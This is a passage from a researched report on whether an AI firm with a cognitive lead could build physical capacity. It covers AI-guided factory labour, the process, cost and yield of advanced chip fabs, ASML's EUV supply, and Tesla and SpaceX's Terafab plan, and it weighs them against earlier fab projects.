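Selling guidance to independent factories would need the least capital, but the factories might not buy it. Innovation Growth Lab reports that the Indian consulting would have cost about $250,000 per plant at market prices and that it raised annual profits by about $325,000. The mills had not bought it on their own, even though it would have paid for itself in about nine months.

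### The German factory

Davidson argues that much of this work would take place abroad, and gives the example of German workers building robots under the direction of American AI. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, so an American company gets more from its AI by trading with them. The first robots built in Germany would then help build the next ones there. Forethought expects this pattern to continue with each generation of robots, leaving most of the new industry outside the country that leads in AI.

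The German manufacturer also learns how to make the robots, which is one way a cognitive lead fades. The US government could forbid American companies to sell such guidance abroad, but the companies would lose a great deal of revenue and might lose their customers to Chinese competitors. Davidson leaves open whether American companies could buy the foreign factories over time, or instruct their AI not to help others copy the products. Buying the factories would give American companies the profits, but the machines would still be subject to German law.

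In Germany, the law would affect this work from the first day, because employees can elect a works council with a legal say over the introduction of equipment that monitors their behaviour or performance. This would include a headset that records every movement. The council could demand limits on how long the company keeps recordings, or a ban on using them in dismissals, and negotiations could take longer than installing the equipment.

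### Refusals and full machines

Workers have good reason to be wary. In the Indian follow-up, firms that had received the full programme had cut employment by a quarter, according to Innovation Growth Lab. For *The Best Manufacturers Build AI with Workers, Not for Them*, Countryman, Oosterhuis and colleagues (2026) collected video diaries from 85 frontline workers in three countries and found them more sceptical about AI than executives. People who distrust the system can leave the headset in a locker or follow bad instructions exactly. Managers may resist because the AI takes over their job, and owners may not want an outside company to see how their factory works.

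Even with everyone's cooperation, the existing machines would limit output. American factories run at a little under 80 per cent of capacity on average, so running them at full capacity would raise output by less than a third. Further gains would have to come from extra shifts, fewer defects or faster machines. A steelworks that already runs day and night might waste less metal under AI direction, but it could not double its output without another furnace.

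An outsider could look for factories that produce more without buying new machines, and for employers that hire beginners for jobs that used to require years of experience. Large headset orders would be weaker evidence, since many companies have bought such devices and hardly used them.

Workers can stop work at any point in this stage. In October 2024, about 45,000 American dockworkers closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days in a dispute over pay and automation. If AI can train beginners in hours, a firm could replace skilled strikers faster than employers can now, but it would still have to find people willing to take their places.

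## What it takes to build and run an advanced chip factory

An AI firm depends on the most advanced logic chips, which do the calculating in an AI system. Only TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung and Intel produce these chips in large numbers, and demand exceeds supply. A firm that wanted its own supply could build a chip factory, or fab, but fabs are among the most complicated factories in the world.

### Making a chip

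Engineers first describe in code what a chip's circuits should do. They test the description in simulation, and software turns it into a layout of wires and transistors (tiny electronic switches). The MI455X, an AI processor from the American company AMD, has 320 billion transistors on 12 pieces of silicon, according to SemiAnalysis' *The EDA Primer From RTL to Silicon*. Designing such a chip costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, cites a 2024 industry survey in which only 14 per cent of chip projects produced a working chip on the first manufacturing attempt and 75 per cent ran late.

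The fab prints the layout onto a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon that is usually 300 millimetres across. It builds up the circuit in layers, and *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023) describes the cycle that most of them go through. One machine deposits a thin film on the wafer, and another adds photoresist, a coating that changes chemically under light. A lithography machine then projects a pattern onto the coating from a mask, which works like a stencil. A chemical bath washes away part of the coating, and an etching machine cuts the pattern into the film below. For some layers, the fab also fires ions (charged atoms) into the silicon to change how well it conducts.

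The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). A laser produces this light by hitting tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second. Glass and air both absorb it, so the machine has to steer it with mirrors in a vacuum.

A design for TSMC's 5-nanometre process needs about 81 masks, according to Patel and Ahmad (2023), in *Embracing Chaos*. (Names such as "5-nanometre" and "2-nanometre" label generations of technology and no longer give the size of any part of the chip.) Altogether, a wafer goes through thousands of steps. These take about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes, according to industry figures from 2021 that Wang cites.

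Fine probes test each chip while it is still part of the wafer. A saw then separates the chips, and a packaging plant mounts the good ones on a base that connects them to the rest of the computer. AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make in separate memory fabs. The packaging plant has to place this memory beside the processor so that data moves quickly between them. Packaging and final testing can add about six weeks, so a customer may wait half a year for an order. Even a firm with an excellent logic fab would have to buy memory and packaging, or build plants for both.

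### Why small errors multiply

If the steps fail independently of each other, the yield, or share of chips that work, is the product of the yields of all the steps:

Y = y₁ × y₂ × … × yₙ

Aalto Nanofab (2023) gives students of microfabrication a formula for yield, the share of chips that work: the success rate of each step raised to the power of the number of steps. With 1,000 steps that each succeed 99 per cent of the time, only about one chip in 23,000 works. The yield rises to 37 per cent if the success rate per step is 99.9 per cent, and to 90 per cent if it is 99.99 per cent.

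Engineers often count defects instead of steps. The simplest model, according to IEEE's *Integrated circuit yield*, is

Y = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the chip. The table applies it to a small chip of one square centimetre and a large AI chip of eight. It assumes that 60 large chips fit on a wafer and that processing the wafer costs $30,000. That price is an estimate for 2-nanometre wafers from the consultancy IBS, which Morphy, in *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag*, reports.

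| Defects per square centimetre | Small chips that work | Large chips that work | Wafer cost per working large chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 2% | $27,000 |
| 0.2 | 82% | 20% | $2,500 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% | $1,100 |

A new fab with five times as many defects as an experienced competitor would therefore pay about 25 times as much for each large chip. In practice the gap is smaller, because defects tend to cluster and a chip with a faulty section may still be usable. Nvidia ships its A100 and H100 processors with about a tenth of the chip switched off, according to Patel and Ahmad.

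Their article also explains why defects are hard to eliminate. A chip may have 100 billion tiny vertical connections, and a single missing one can ruin it. If one layer sits a nanometre too far to the left and the next a nanometre too far to the right, their features are two nanometres out of line. The instruments that measure this misalignment have errors of their own, which can take up more than a quarter of the total error allowed. Even machines of the same model differ, so fabs try a mask on several EUV machines and may then use it only on the one that gives the best yield. A newcomer with a perfect copy of TSMC's instructions would still have to adjust them to its own machines.

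### From the site to volume production

Before building anything, the firm has to choose a generation of chips and a first customer. The customer's design helps engineers calibrate the production line (Deep in Tech Newsletter, *Inside the new $50 billion chip factory in Texas*, 2025). An AI firm has an advantage because it can be its own first customer.

The site needs permits for construction, chemicals, air emissions and wastewater. It also needs its own electrical substations, a central utility plant and a water-treatment plant. A large fab can draw 100 megawatts or more and use tens of millions of litres of water a day. Much of this water must be ultrapure, because minerals in tap water would stay on the wafers after rinsing.

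Building a fab is a huge job. Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte, a company that has worked on nearly 300 fabs, described a typical large one to Semiconductor Digest. It has 40,000 square metres of clean room, where filters keep dust off the wafers, and takes about 600,000 cubic metres of concrete and 30–40 million hours of work to build. Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works* puts the construction workforce at 6,000. If each worked 2,000 hours a year, the job would take about three years. Finishing in 20 months would require more than 10,000 workers, probably in shifts. AI-directed human labour could help, since it might let builders train people who have never worked on a fab.

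The clean room has to hold about 2,000 production machines, which the industry calls tools, each with around 50 connections for power, gases, water and other supplies. Builders can assemble much of the piping elsewhere and bring it in on racks, according to JE Dunn's *Closing The Loop*, but they have to finish and check the clean room before they install the tools. The firm cannot wait until then to order the tools, because some equipment takes more than 18 months to deliver, according to Peddie's *Terafab*, an analysis of a fab that Tesla and SpaceX plan to build.

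Next the engineers develop the process by finding the right temperature, gas, pressure and duration for every step. A newcomer could license a process, as the Japanese start-up Rapidus did from IBM, but would still have to make it work on its own tools. Engineers then run wafers, look for defects, change the settings and run more. TSMC entered this stage of its 2-nanometre process with fewer defects than its three previous generations had at the same point, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density*. TSMC could build on what it had learned from those generations, experience that a new company would lack.

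Once yields are high enough to cover costs, the fab adds tools and starts more wafers each month. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, says building a fab takes two to three years and reaching full production takes another one to two, with "no shortcuts" (quoted in SemiWiki).

### What a fab costs, and where

Before 2-nanometre chips went into production, IBS estimated that a 2-nanometre fab starting 50,000 wafers a month would cost $28 billion. IBS put this $8 billion above the cost of a 3-nanometre fab, mainly because a 2-nanometre fab needs more EUV machines. The $28 billion figure is often repeated as the cost of an American fab that would take 38 months to build, but the construction time comes from a different source, and Morphy's article does not tie the cost to the United States.

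The 38-month figure comes from Blaschitz's comparison of regions and covers permits, design and construction up to the first wafers for American fabs in general. The same work takes about 20 months in Taiwan and 34 in Europe. TrendForce gives about 23 months for Singapore and Malaysia, and attributes the delays in America and Europe mainly to slow permits and to builders who cannot work around the clock. None of these figures includes the time a fab needs to reach good yields.

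Blaschitz estimates that building a chip factory costs twice as much in America as in Taiwan, while TSMC says it costs four to five times as much, according to Digital Citizen's *TSMC Says US Chip Fabs Cost Up to Five Times More*. TSMC has an interest in a high figure because it negotiates with the American government over subsidies and tariffs.

A difference in construction costs changes the total cost of a fab by a much smaller percentage, because tools make up most of the total and their prices are similar everywhere. If a fab needs $17 billion of tools and a building that costs $3 billion in Taiwan, the total is $20 billion. If the building costs twice as much in America, the total rises by 15 per cent, and if it costs five times as much, by 60 per cent. Hutcheson (2025), in *The Chip Insider®*, compared two hypothetical fabs of the same size, age and equipment and found that an American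 wafer would cost less than 10 per cent more. Another model from Hutcheson's company, TechInsights, puts the cost of an American wafer at more than double.

The newest Taiwanese figure is around NT$300 billion (roughly $10 billion) for each of TSMC's next 2-nanometre fabs, according to a local newspaper report that TrendForce summarises. This is little more than a third of IBS's figure, but the fabs may differ in size. A firm with $28 billion could probably pay for a fab in either country, so if it is in a hurry, the 18-month difference between Taiwan and the United States may matter more than the price.

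### The supply of lithography machines

Every fab that uses EUV light buys its EUV machines from the Dutch company ASML, the only company that makes them. ASML (2026) expects to have the capacity to make about 65 of its standard EUV machines in 2026. It plans to increase this by 30 per cent in 2027, to about 85, and is looking into another 30 per cent increase in 2028, to about 110.

Wei said in 2022 that one machine cost €200 million and a fab needed 20 to 30 of them (Taipei Times, 2022). On those figures, ASML's output in 2026 would equip two or three new fabs, and its output in 2028 four or five. A fab with 25 machines would take well over a third of the 2026 output. The true number of new fabs is lower, because memory makers and existing fabs also buy the machines and newer processes use more of them.

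ASML said in October 2026 that its planned capacity would not fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028 (Evertiq, *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028*, 2026). Shilov reports that customers are trying to secure orders for 2030 (*ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*, 2026). A newcomer would have to join the queue, persuade ASML to supply it sooner, or buy another company's place.

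The $900 billion a year that a firm might earn from 3 per cent of the world's office wages would, on paper, buy about 32 fabs at IBS's price of $28 billion each. These would need between 640 and 960 EUV machines, or about 10 to 15 years of ASML's output at the 2026 rate. Money has some effect on this limit. Hsiao (2026), in *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint*, reports that ASML can increase output by 30 per cent in each of two years without building new clean rooms, and that it now has room to raise prices. Growth of 30 per cent a year would double output in about 2.6 years. AI might help ASML go faster, but its suppliers would also have to expand, including the German company Zeiss, the only maker of the mirrors.

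ASML also makes a newer EUV machine, called High NA, that prints finer details. Intel has begun using it in volume production for some of its processors, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). The machine may reduce the number of exposures a chip needs, but chipmakers remain just as dependent on ASML.

### What better software could speed up

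Design is probably where AI would save the most time. The design-software company Synopsys reports that AI agents can produce and check a circuit description up to 50 times faster in one workflow. Its competitor Cadence says a checking task that used to take five weeks now takes less than a day. Wang warns that these are the vendors' own figures for selected tasks and don't measure how much sooner a whole chip is ready.

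In a hypothetical chip project described by Wang, design takes 15 per cent of the time, checking the design 35 per cent, physical layout and its checks 20 per cent, manufacturing 20 per cent and testing the finished chip 10 per cent. In Wang's middle scenario for the next three to five years, AI saves 32 per cent of the total time, and in the most optimistic it saves half. A superhuman AI could save more, but even if it did the first three stages instantly, making and testing the chip would still take 30 per cent of the original time, or about eleven months of a three-year project.

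Software also prepares the masks. Light bends around small features, so engineers distort the pattern on the mask to get the right shape on the wafer. Nvidia, TSMC and Synopsys have made some of the calculations for this 40–60 times faster. *VPEvolve* (2026) automates part of the judgement behind them. It gives a language model the process manuals, an analysis of the chip's layout and access to commercial software, and lets it edit the correction rules and learn from each trial. The model was tested in simulation, with ten runs of the software per case, on a benchmark derived from a 45-nanometre design kit, which is many generations behind a modern fab. A more capable AI could probably do much of this work at the leading edge too.

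Better scheduling would help in a busy fab. Patel and Ahmad describe a large one with about 250,000 wafers in progress, of which 100,000 finish each month, so the average wafer spends two and a half months there. *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (2026) defines this time as processing, waiting and transport. Scheduling software can cut the waiting, but not the time a process step takes, such as growing a film. Fabs already rush urgent batches past the queues, which delays other customers' wafers. A new fab has fewer queues, so scheduling would save it less time in its first year, when time is most valuable.

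Current AI tools speed up the building and running of fabs only slightly. McKinsey's *Revolutionizing semiconductor fab operations with AI* describes a North American project that used AI to plan construction and finished two months, or 10 per cent, sooner. It also estimates that AI can raise the output of equipment by 3–5 per cent, reduce downtime by 30 per cent and shorten the nine-to-twelve-month reviews of process changes by up to a fifth. McKinsey sells advice on such projects, so its estimates may be generous for today's tools. A firm with a large cognitive lead might exceed them, since an AI that understood the process better than any engineer might need far fewer reviews.

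Experiments on real wafers are harder to speed up. If each experiment depends on the result of the previous one, and a wafer takes 12 weeks, engineers can complete about four rounds a year. They already compensate by running many variations at once and by putting some wafers through only the steps they want to study. An AI could choose these experiments better and learn more from each, perhaps achieving in three rounds what now takes ten. But it would still have to wait for the wafers, and some defects appear only after a wafer has gone through every step.

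### Two timelines for a newcomer

The table gives two rough timelines for a firm that has the money but no fab, no process and no place in ASML's queue.

| Stage | Ordinary case, United States | Best case, Taiwanese building speed |
|---|---|---|
| Permits, construction and installation | 38 months | 20 months |
| Extra wait for lithography machines | 6 months | None |
| Making the process work | 24 months | 6 months |
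| Raising yield and output | 18 months | 9 months |
| Total | 86 months, or about seven years | 35 months, or about three years |

The building times come from Blaschitz, and the 18 months for raising yield and output is the middle of Wei's range. The other figures are assumptions. In the ordinary case, ASML delivers in 2030 and the firm develops its process mostly by itself. In the best case, the firm buys another company's place in ASML's queue and licenses a working process. Its AI then needs only two full rounds of wafers to get the process running and three more to reach volume production. Packaging and memory must also be ready by then, or the fab's chips will be unusable.

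Three years is very fast for a new chipmaker, but it is twice as long as the 18-month software lead in the example at the start of this report. A firm with a lead that short would have to start building the fab before it knew whether it would get the lead. The project could also fail late and expensively, for example if the building and tools were ready but yields stayed at 10 per cent.

Outsiders would have plenty of warning that a company was building an advanced chip factory. Applications for power and water connections come first, followed by large tool orders. Peddie expects to judge whether Terafab is real by its equipment purchases and ASML's orders. Later, the best evidence of progress would be working chips delivered to customers, since a company can announce its first wafer long before it has a useful yield.

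### Can AI replace experience?

Many people in the industry think that experience is the main obstacle. Peddie points out that in the modern era no newcomer has built a competitive leading-edge foundry (a fab that makes chips for other companies). Amazon and Google design their own chips but have never tried to manufacture them. Culpium's *TSMC to Musk* quotes Wei as saying that a foundry needs technology leadership, manufacturing excellence, customer trust and service. Wei would prefer customers not to build their own fabs, but Intel's long struggle to catch up with TSMC suggests that his warning is sincere.

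Some of this experience is tacit knowledge, which people have never written down. Blaschitz told Semiconductor Digest that Taiwanese construction drawings leave out half the details that Western ones include, because the builders do the work every day and don't need them. An AI that read every such drawing would still not learn what the builders know. The laboratory trial in the previous section, where chatbots gave beginners little measurable help, suggests a similar limit.

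However, a firm with superhuman AI could assign the equivalent of a million process engineers to the problem, while chip companies complain that they cannot hire enough. It could also hire some of the people with the tacit knowledge and record how they work. Chipmakers already write down a great deal. According to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*, TSMC's largest fabs share standard recipes, tool settings and yield methods through one control system, and the company says a related programme made transfers of its 2-nanometre technology 20 per cent faster than those of the previous generation. TSMC spent nearly five years on its first Arizona fab but plans to build later ones in about two, according to *TSMC to reportedly speed up fab building in the US*. This suggests that an organisation can learn to build in a new country quickly, although TSMC already knew how to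 make the chips.

A firm that made chips only for itself would not need to win customers' trust, and could accept yields that would bankrupt a foundry. If an AI processor sells for $30,000 and each piece of silicon in it costs $1,100, the firm can afford to throw away many defective pieces. A mediocre fab might therefore be good enough, at least while chips are scarce.

Expert labour would help most in developing the manufacturing process, where there is much to work out and wafers give clear feedback. It would do less to increase the supply of tools. TSMC's records and production-line measurements are private, so a newcomer would have to generate its own data, one round of wafers at a time. A large cognitive lead could plausibly take several years off the ordinary timeline, but the first fab would still take about three years, and ASML's output would limit how many more could follow.

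## Terafab and the other ways to secure chips

A new fab takes at least three years to build, and most AI companies have decided not to try. They buy chips from Nvidia, design chips for other companies to make, or rent computers from someone who has done either. Tesla and SpaceX, which owns xAI, are the exceptions. In March 2026 they announced Terafab, a plan to build the world's largest chip factory. It is the best test so far of whether a company that has never made advanced chips can start making them.

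### The choices short of building

Buying finished chips is the quickest option. A company with cash and a place in the queue can have them in months, but at a high markup. In recent years Nvidia has kept roughly 70 to 75 cents of each dollar of sales as gross profit. At that margin, a processor that sells for $30,000 costs $7,500 to $9,000 to make.

A company can avoid some of that margin by designing its own chips. Google has used its tensor processing units (TPUs) since 2015, and they also run Anthropic's Claude, according to The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX targets in-house GPUs as it warns investors of chip supply, costs* (2026). Amazon bought the chip design company Annapurna Labs in 2015 and now offers its own Trainium chips. Meta also has a design programme. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it would develop chips with Broadcom, an American company that helps customers turn designs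 into products, and install 10 gigawatts of them by the end of 2029. That month, Anthropic signed a deal for up to a million TPUs. It also uses Amazon and Nvidia chips, so it can move work between three suppliers.

A first chip design takes two or three years, and TSMC still makes nearly all of these chips, so a better design won't get a firm more wafers if TSMC has no spare capacity. Even Google runs short of chips. In June 2026 it agreed to rent about 110,000 Nvidia processors from SpaceX for $920 million a month, according to *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors. That is about $11.50 per processor per hour, more than three times the late-2025 rent for an H100, although these are probably newer processors.

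A firm can also pay a foundry to reserve capacity. Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract with Samsung in July 2025 for a future chip called AI6. The preceding chip, AI5, illustrates why a reservation is useful. According to 张 (2026), in *400亿美元大单！马斯克旗下Terafab考虑向ASML采购光刻机*, AI5 may miss its 2027 date for mass production, partly because Global Unichip, a Taiwanese company that helps with the design, gave its limited TSMC capacity to more profitable orders from Microsoft and Google. SpaceX faces the same risk. Blockport's *SpaceX S-1 Says Terafab May Make GPUs as AI Demand Rises* reports that SpaceX told investors it has no long-term contracts with many of its direct chip suppliers.

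Buying a chipmaker would provide a working manufacturing process along with the fabs, but there are only three leading-edge chipmakers, and governments care about all of them. Taiwan would be very unlikely to let a foreign company buy TSMC, and the US government has owned about a tenth of Intel since August 2025. OpenAI has taken a smaller step with AMD, which gave it the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, as OpenAI buys 6 gigawatts of processors. But AMD has no fabs, so the shares don't bring OpenAI closer to making chips.

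The times in the table are rough estimates for a company that starts now.

| Way to get chips | Time to first chips | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy or rent finished chips | Months | All the leading developers | High prices and the supplier's queue |
| Design chips for a foundry to make | Two to three years | Google, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI | Dependence on the same few foundries |
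| Reserve foundry capacity | One to three years | Tesla, at Samsung | Payments fall due even if demand drops |
| Buy or join a chipmaker | One to two years for approval | Tesla and SpaceX have a loose partnership with Intel | Governments can refuse and staff can leave |
| Build a fab | Three to seven years | Tesla and SpaceX | The firm lacks tools, a process and experience |

### What Tesla and SpaceX have announced

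Elon Musk, who runs both companies, raised the idea at Tesla's shareholder meeting in November 2025. According to the blogger damnang2, he told investors in January 2026 that Tesla needed a very large American fab for logic, memory and packaging because chip supply would hold it back within three to four years.

The announced cost then rose quickly, from about $20 billion in March to $25 billion in April. In May, a public notice in Grimes County, Texas, put the initial phases at $55 billion and the whole project at up to $119 billion, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Flags at Least $55 Billion Investment in Chip Plant* (2026). In August, the state put the first phase alone at more than $16.8 billion, with 3,000 jobs and a $30 million grant, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County* (2026).

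Tesla is building a research fab, where engineers would learn to make chips, beside its car factory near Austin, Texas. Terafab's main plant would stand near the Gibbons Creek Reservoir in Grimes County, roughly 70 miles from Houston. It would cover 100 million square feet, or about nine square kilometres, and Musk calls it the largest building in the world, according to ABC News' *What to know about Elon Musk's massive $16.8 billion chip factory* (2026). Terafab would make one type of chip for Tesla's cars and humanoid robots, and another, able to withstand radiation, for data centres that SpaceX wants to put in orbit.

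Musk wants to put every stage under one roof so that his engineers can revise a chip in weeks instead of the usual six to nine months. This would save time on shipping and waiting for other companies. But an advanced wafer spends at least 12 weeks in an ordinary fab, so "weeks" is realistic only for small batches that get priority at every step.

### What they have signed and built

Much less of Terafab is binding than the announcements suggest. Grimes County commissioners approved a tax agreement four to one on June 3, according to Texas Border Business' *SpaceX's Proposed $55 Billion Terafab Project Moves Forward in Texas*. The agreement requires SpaceX to invest $5 billion by the end of 2030, though $4.5 billion would be enough to comply. SpaceX can leave at any time on 30 days' notice, which capefearadvisors estimated in July would cost it about $10 million.

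| | Announced | Signed, filed or built by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Up to $119 billion | $5 billion by the end of 2030, with a right to leave |
| Jobs | 3,000 | 1,800 by the end of 2035, including transfers from Musk's other companies |
| Manufacturing process | Intel's 14A | A general framework that leaves Intel free to go |
| EUV machines | Up to 100 by 2030 | First delivery put off from late 2026 to early 2027 |
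| Test production | Mid-2027 | Research fab under construction since April 2026 |
| Volume production | Third or fourth quarter of 2028 | A state filing that expects $4.2 billion of property on the main site in 2028 |

When the companies announced Terafab, Peddie suggested that it might be "the most expensive negotiating tactic in history". The low cost of leaving the project supports that suspicion. A credible threat to build a fab could persuade TSMC and Samsung to offer Tesla better terms. But Tesla did not need to start a research fab or hire a manufacturing director to make that threat, so the companies probably do mean to build something.

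They also have a strong reason to. SpaceX warns in its prospectus that its plans for AI in orbit need "significantly more" chips than it can now get, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX admits it can't find enough chips for orbital AI yet*. SpaceX is still a very large customer of Nvidia and is planning a training cluster of 440,000 Nvidia processors.

### Does the schedule add up?

Musk called the 2028 date highly aspirational, with "big error bars", according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite*. Volume production in the third quarter of 2028 would come 28 to 30 months after the announcement, compared with 35 months in the best case from the previous section. At the ordinary American pace, it would begin in 2033.

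The research fab is already behind schedule. SemiAnalysis expects construction of the building to take 15 months and installing equipment to take another six, according to Tom's Hardware's *Terafab will reportedly receive its first ASML EUV tool in mid-2027*. Counting from April 2026, Tesla would process its first wafers around the start of 2028, half a year after the target for test production. The same article gives mid-2027 as the delivery date for the first EUV machine, while newer reports give early 2027. In either case, Tesla couldn't install the machine until the building was ready.

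Terafab has told ASML that it may need up to 100 EUV machines by 2030, but ASML has left nearly all of them out of its internal forecasts because it considers the plan too aggressive, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克豪掷400亿美元欲买100台光刻机！阿斯麦却不敢把订单算进去* (2026). ASML delivered 48 EUV machines in 2025. If its output reaches 110 a year in 2028 and stays there, 100 machines would be about a third of all those made from 2027 to 2029, or about a quarter if deliveries ran through 2030.

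The reports value this order at $40 billion, or $400 million per machine. That is about twice the 2022 price of a standard machine, so the total may be too high unless many of the machines are the newer High NA type. Even at half the price, they would cost $20 billion. In its filings with the state, SpaceX expects to have only about $18 billion of property of every kind in Grimes County by 2030. The filings give taxable values after depreciation, and SpaceX may have expanded its plans since, but the two figures can hardly both describe the same project.

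The longer-term target has a similar problem. According to 张, Terafab has told equipment suppliers that it wants to process a million wafers a month by 2032, 300,000 of them logic and 700,000 memory. The logic wafers alone would take six fabs of the size that IBS priced at $28 billion, or $168 billion in total. That is more than the $119 billion for the whole project, which includes memory.

A million wafers a month would also fall short of the project's stated goal of a terawatt of computing hardware each year. If each logic wafer gave 60 large chips, every chip worked, and each used a kilowatt including its share of the server, the plant would make 216 gigawatts of hardware a year, about a fifth of a terawatt. At the 45 per cent yield in the previous section's table, it would make less than a tenth. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Elon Musk's TeraFab* estimates that the full goal would take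 more than 150 fabs and trillions of dollars. The terawatt is best read as an aspiration. Even a tenth of it would be about fifty times the computing capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and would change SpaceX's position completely.

### Intel's part

A newcomer needs a manufacturing process, and TSMC and Samsung guard theirs. Intel is willing to license its own, which makes it the most important partner in the project. It joined in April 2026, and Musk says the main plant will use 14A, the successor to the 18A process that Intel brought into volume production in late 2025. Intel also has the most experience with High-NA EUV machines. By September it had run a million wafers through them, about three-quarters of the world total, according to *Intel says it has already passed a million High-NA EUV wafers* (Amir, 2026).

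The partnership is still loose. Electrek (2026) reports that SpaceX's prospectus describes only "a general framework" with Tesla and warns that neither Tesla nor Intel has to stay. In April it was unclear whether Intel or Musk's companies would run the process inside the plant. This matters because if Intel runs it with its own engineers and recipes, Musk's companies would have a supply of chips without having learned to make them.

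Tesla has begun to acquire some of the knowledge. In June it hired Gary Jiang, who had spent 17 years at Intel and led tool installation and the increase in production for 18A. Tesla is also talking to Intel about having it make AI5 if Terafab runs late. Each company has some bargaining power, because Intel needs customers as well. In 2025 Intel warned that it might stop developing 14A if no large outside customer committed to it.

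Intel cannot solve the memory problem, because it does not make high-bandwidth memory. TechInsights' *Terafab's Memory Wall* (2026) lists the possible routes as partnering with Samsung, SK Hynix or Micron, or developing the technology in-house. The three memory makers can sell every memory chip they make, so it is hard to see why one of them would help a customer become a competitor.

### How other attempts have gone

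Samsung's fab in Taylor, Texas, is the closest comparison to Terafab, since it is in the same state and began with almost the same budget. Samsung announced it in November 2021 at $17 billion and planned to start production in 2024. Late in 2026, the plant was running trial production of Tesla's AI5. Part of the delay came from a lack of customers, a problem Terafab would not have, but Samsung had decades of experience and other fabs in Texas to draw on.

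TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020, with a budget of $12 billion and production due in 2024. In 2023 it moved the date to 2025 because it could not find enough skilled workers to install the equipment, but volume production began at the end of 2024, with early yields matching those in Taiwan. By then TSMC had sent over many of its own staff. In March 2025 it raised its total planned investment in America to $165 billion, but its staff are hard to move in large numbers. According to SemiAnalysis, 87 per cent of TSMC's employees work in Taiwan, where it also has more than 90 per cent of its capacity.

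Rapidus in Japan is closer to Terafab in method. Eight large Japanese companies backed its founding in August 2022, and it licensed a 2-nanometre process from IBM, whose researchers trained its engineers. It began building in September 2023, started a pilot line in April 2025 and showed working transistors that July. By then the Japanese government had promised about ¥1.7 trillion (around $11 billion), out of an expected total of ¥5 trillion. Rapidus planned volume production for 2027. Its record suggests that a newcomer with a licensed process, a patient government and quick builders can make a few working devices in three years. Rapidus had not yet made millions of chips at a profit, which is much harder.

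Intel shows that experience and money are not always enough. It opened its factories to outside customers in 2021, and its manufacturing business lost $13.4 billion in 2024. In 2022 it announced an Ohio site that would start production in 2025, but it has since delayed production until 2030 or 2031. Intel slowed the work to match its finances and demand, which an AI company with plenty of cash and its own need for chips might not have to do.

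China is trying to replace its foreign suppliers as well as build fabs. The Netherlands has not allowed ASML to sell extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to China since 2019. SMIC, China's largest foundry, made a 7-nanometre chip for a Huawei phone in 2023 using older lithography machines and repeated exposures, which raise costs and lower yields. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen. The machine produced EUV light but had not made working chips. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took about 12 years to go from its first research machines to mass production.

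| Project | Start | Money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, first Arizona fab | 2020 | $12 billion at first | Volume production after four and a half years |
| Samsung, Taylor | 2021 | $17 billion at first | Trial production of AI5 in late 2026 |
| Intel, Ohio | 2022 | $20 billion at first | Production moved from 2025 to 2030 or 2031 |
| Rapidus | 2022 | About ¥5 trillion planned | Working transistors after three years |
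| China's EUV machine | Export ban in 2019 | Undisclosed | Prototype in 2025 that had made no chips |

### Owning, running and supplying a fab

An AI company could own an advanced fab. Anthropic and SpaceX each have enough cash for one at $28 billion, and builders, landowners and tool makers will do business with anyone who pays. If Tesla and SpaceX persist, their first Texas plant seems more likely to reach useful output between 2030 and 2032 than in 2028. They could also reduce the project to a research fab and a packaging plant and still present it as progress.

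Running the fab as well as TSMC runs its own is much less likely. The blog post *Terafab: One Terawatt of Compute Per Year* argues that Musk cannot repeat what he did with rockets, because the chip industry has no obvious waste to cut and no lazy incumbent to beat, and that developing a leading-edge process from scratch would take a decade. A large cognitive lead might shorten that, but no one has shown this in a real fab.

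The firm may not need to match TSMC. At Nvidia's margins, a company whose chips cost twice as much to make as Nvidia's would still save 40 to 50 per cent on each one compared with buying from Nvidia. That assumes its designs are as good as Nvidia's and that it can buy the memory.

No AI company could do without outside suppliers soon enough to matter here. China has had strong reasons to try, a vast budget, former ASML employees and machines to take apart, yet it is still years from making chips with its own EUV machines. Superhuman AI might make such a machine much faster to design, but the firm would still have to produce mirrors, lasers and hundreds of other parts to extraordinary precision, each of which needs its own specialised factory. For at least the first several years, a company that owned a fab would depend on ASML, Intel and a memory maker instead of Nvidia and TSMC.

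An outsider could follow Terafab's progress through these signs, roughly in the order they should appear:

- SpaceX makes its payments to the county and stays past June 1, 2027, after which leaving becomes more expensive.
- Intel reports a signed process licence in its own accounts. This would be the project's first firm agreement on technology.
- A memory maker joins, or the companies hire a large team of memory engineers.
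- ASML includes Terafab in its forecasts and ships machines by the dozen.
- The research fab produces working chips that independent laboratories can examine.
- Tesla and SpaceX buy fewer chips from Nvidia, TSMC and Samsung while their own use of computing keeps growing.

Only the last of these would show that the fab had changed the companies' position.

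## Finding enough electricity

A firm that has its chips still needs electricity to run them. If it later built factories, they would need far more electricity than its computers.

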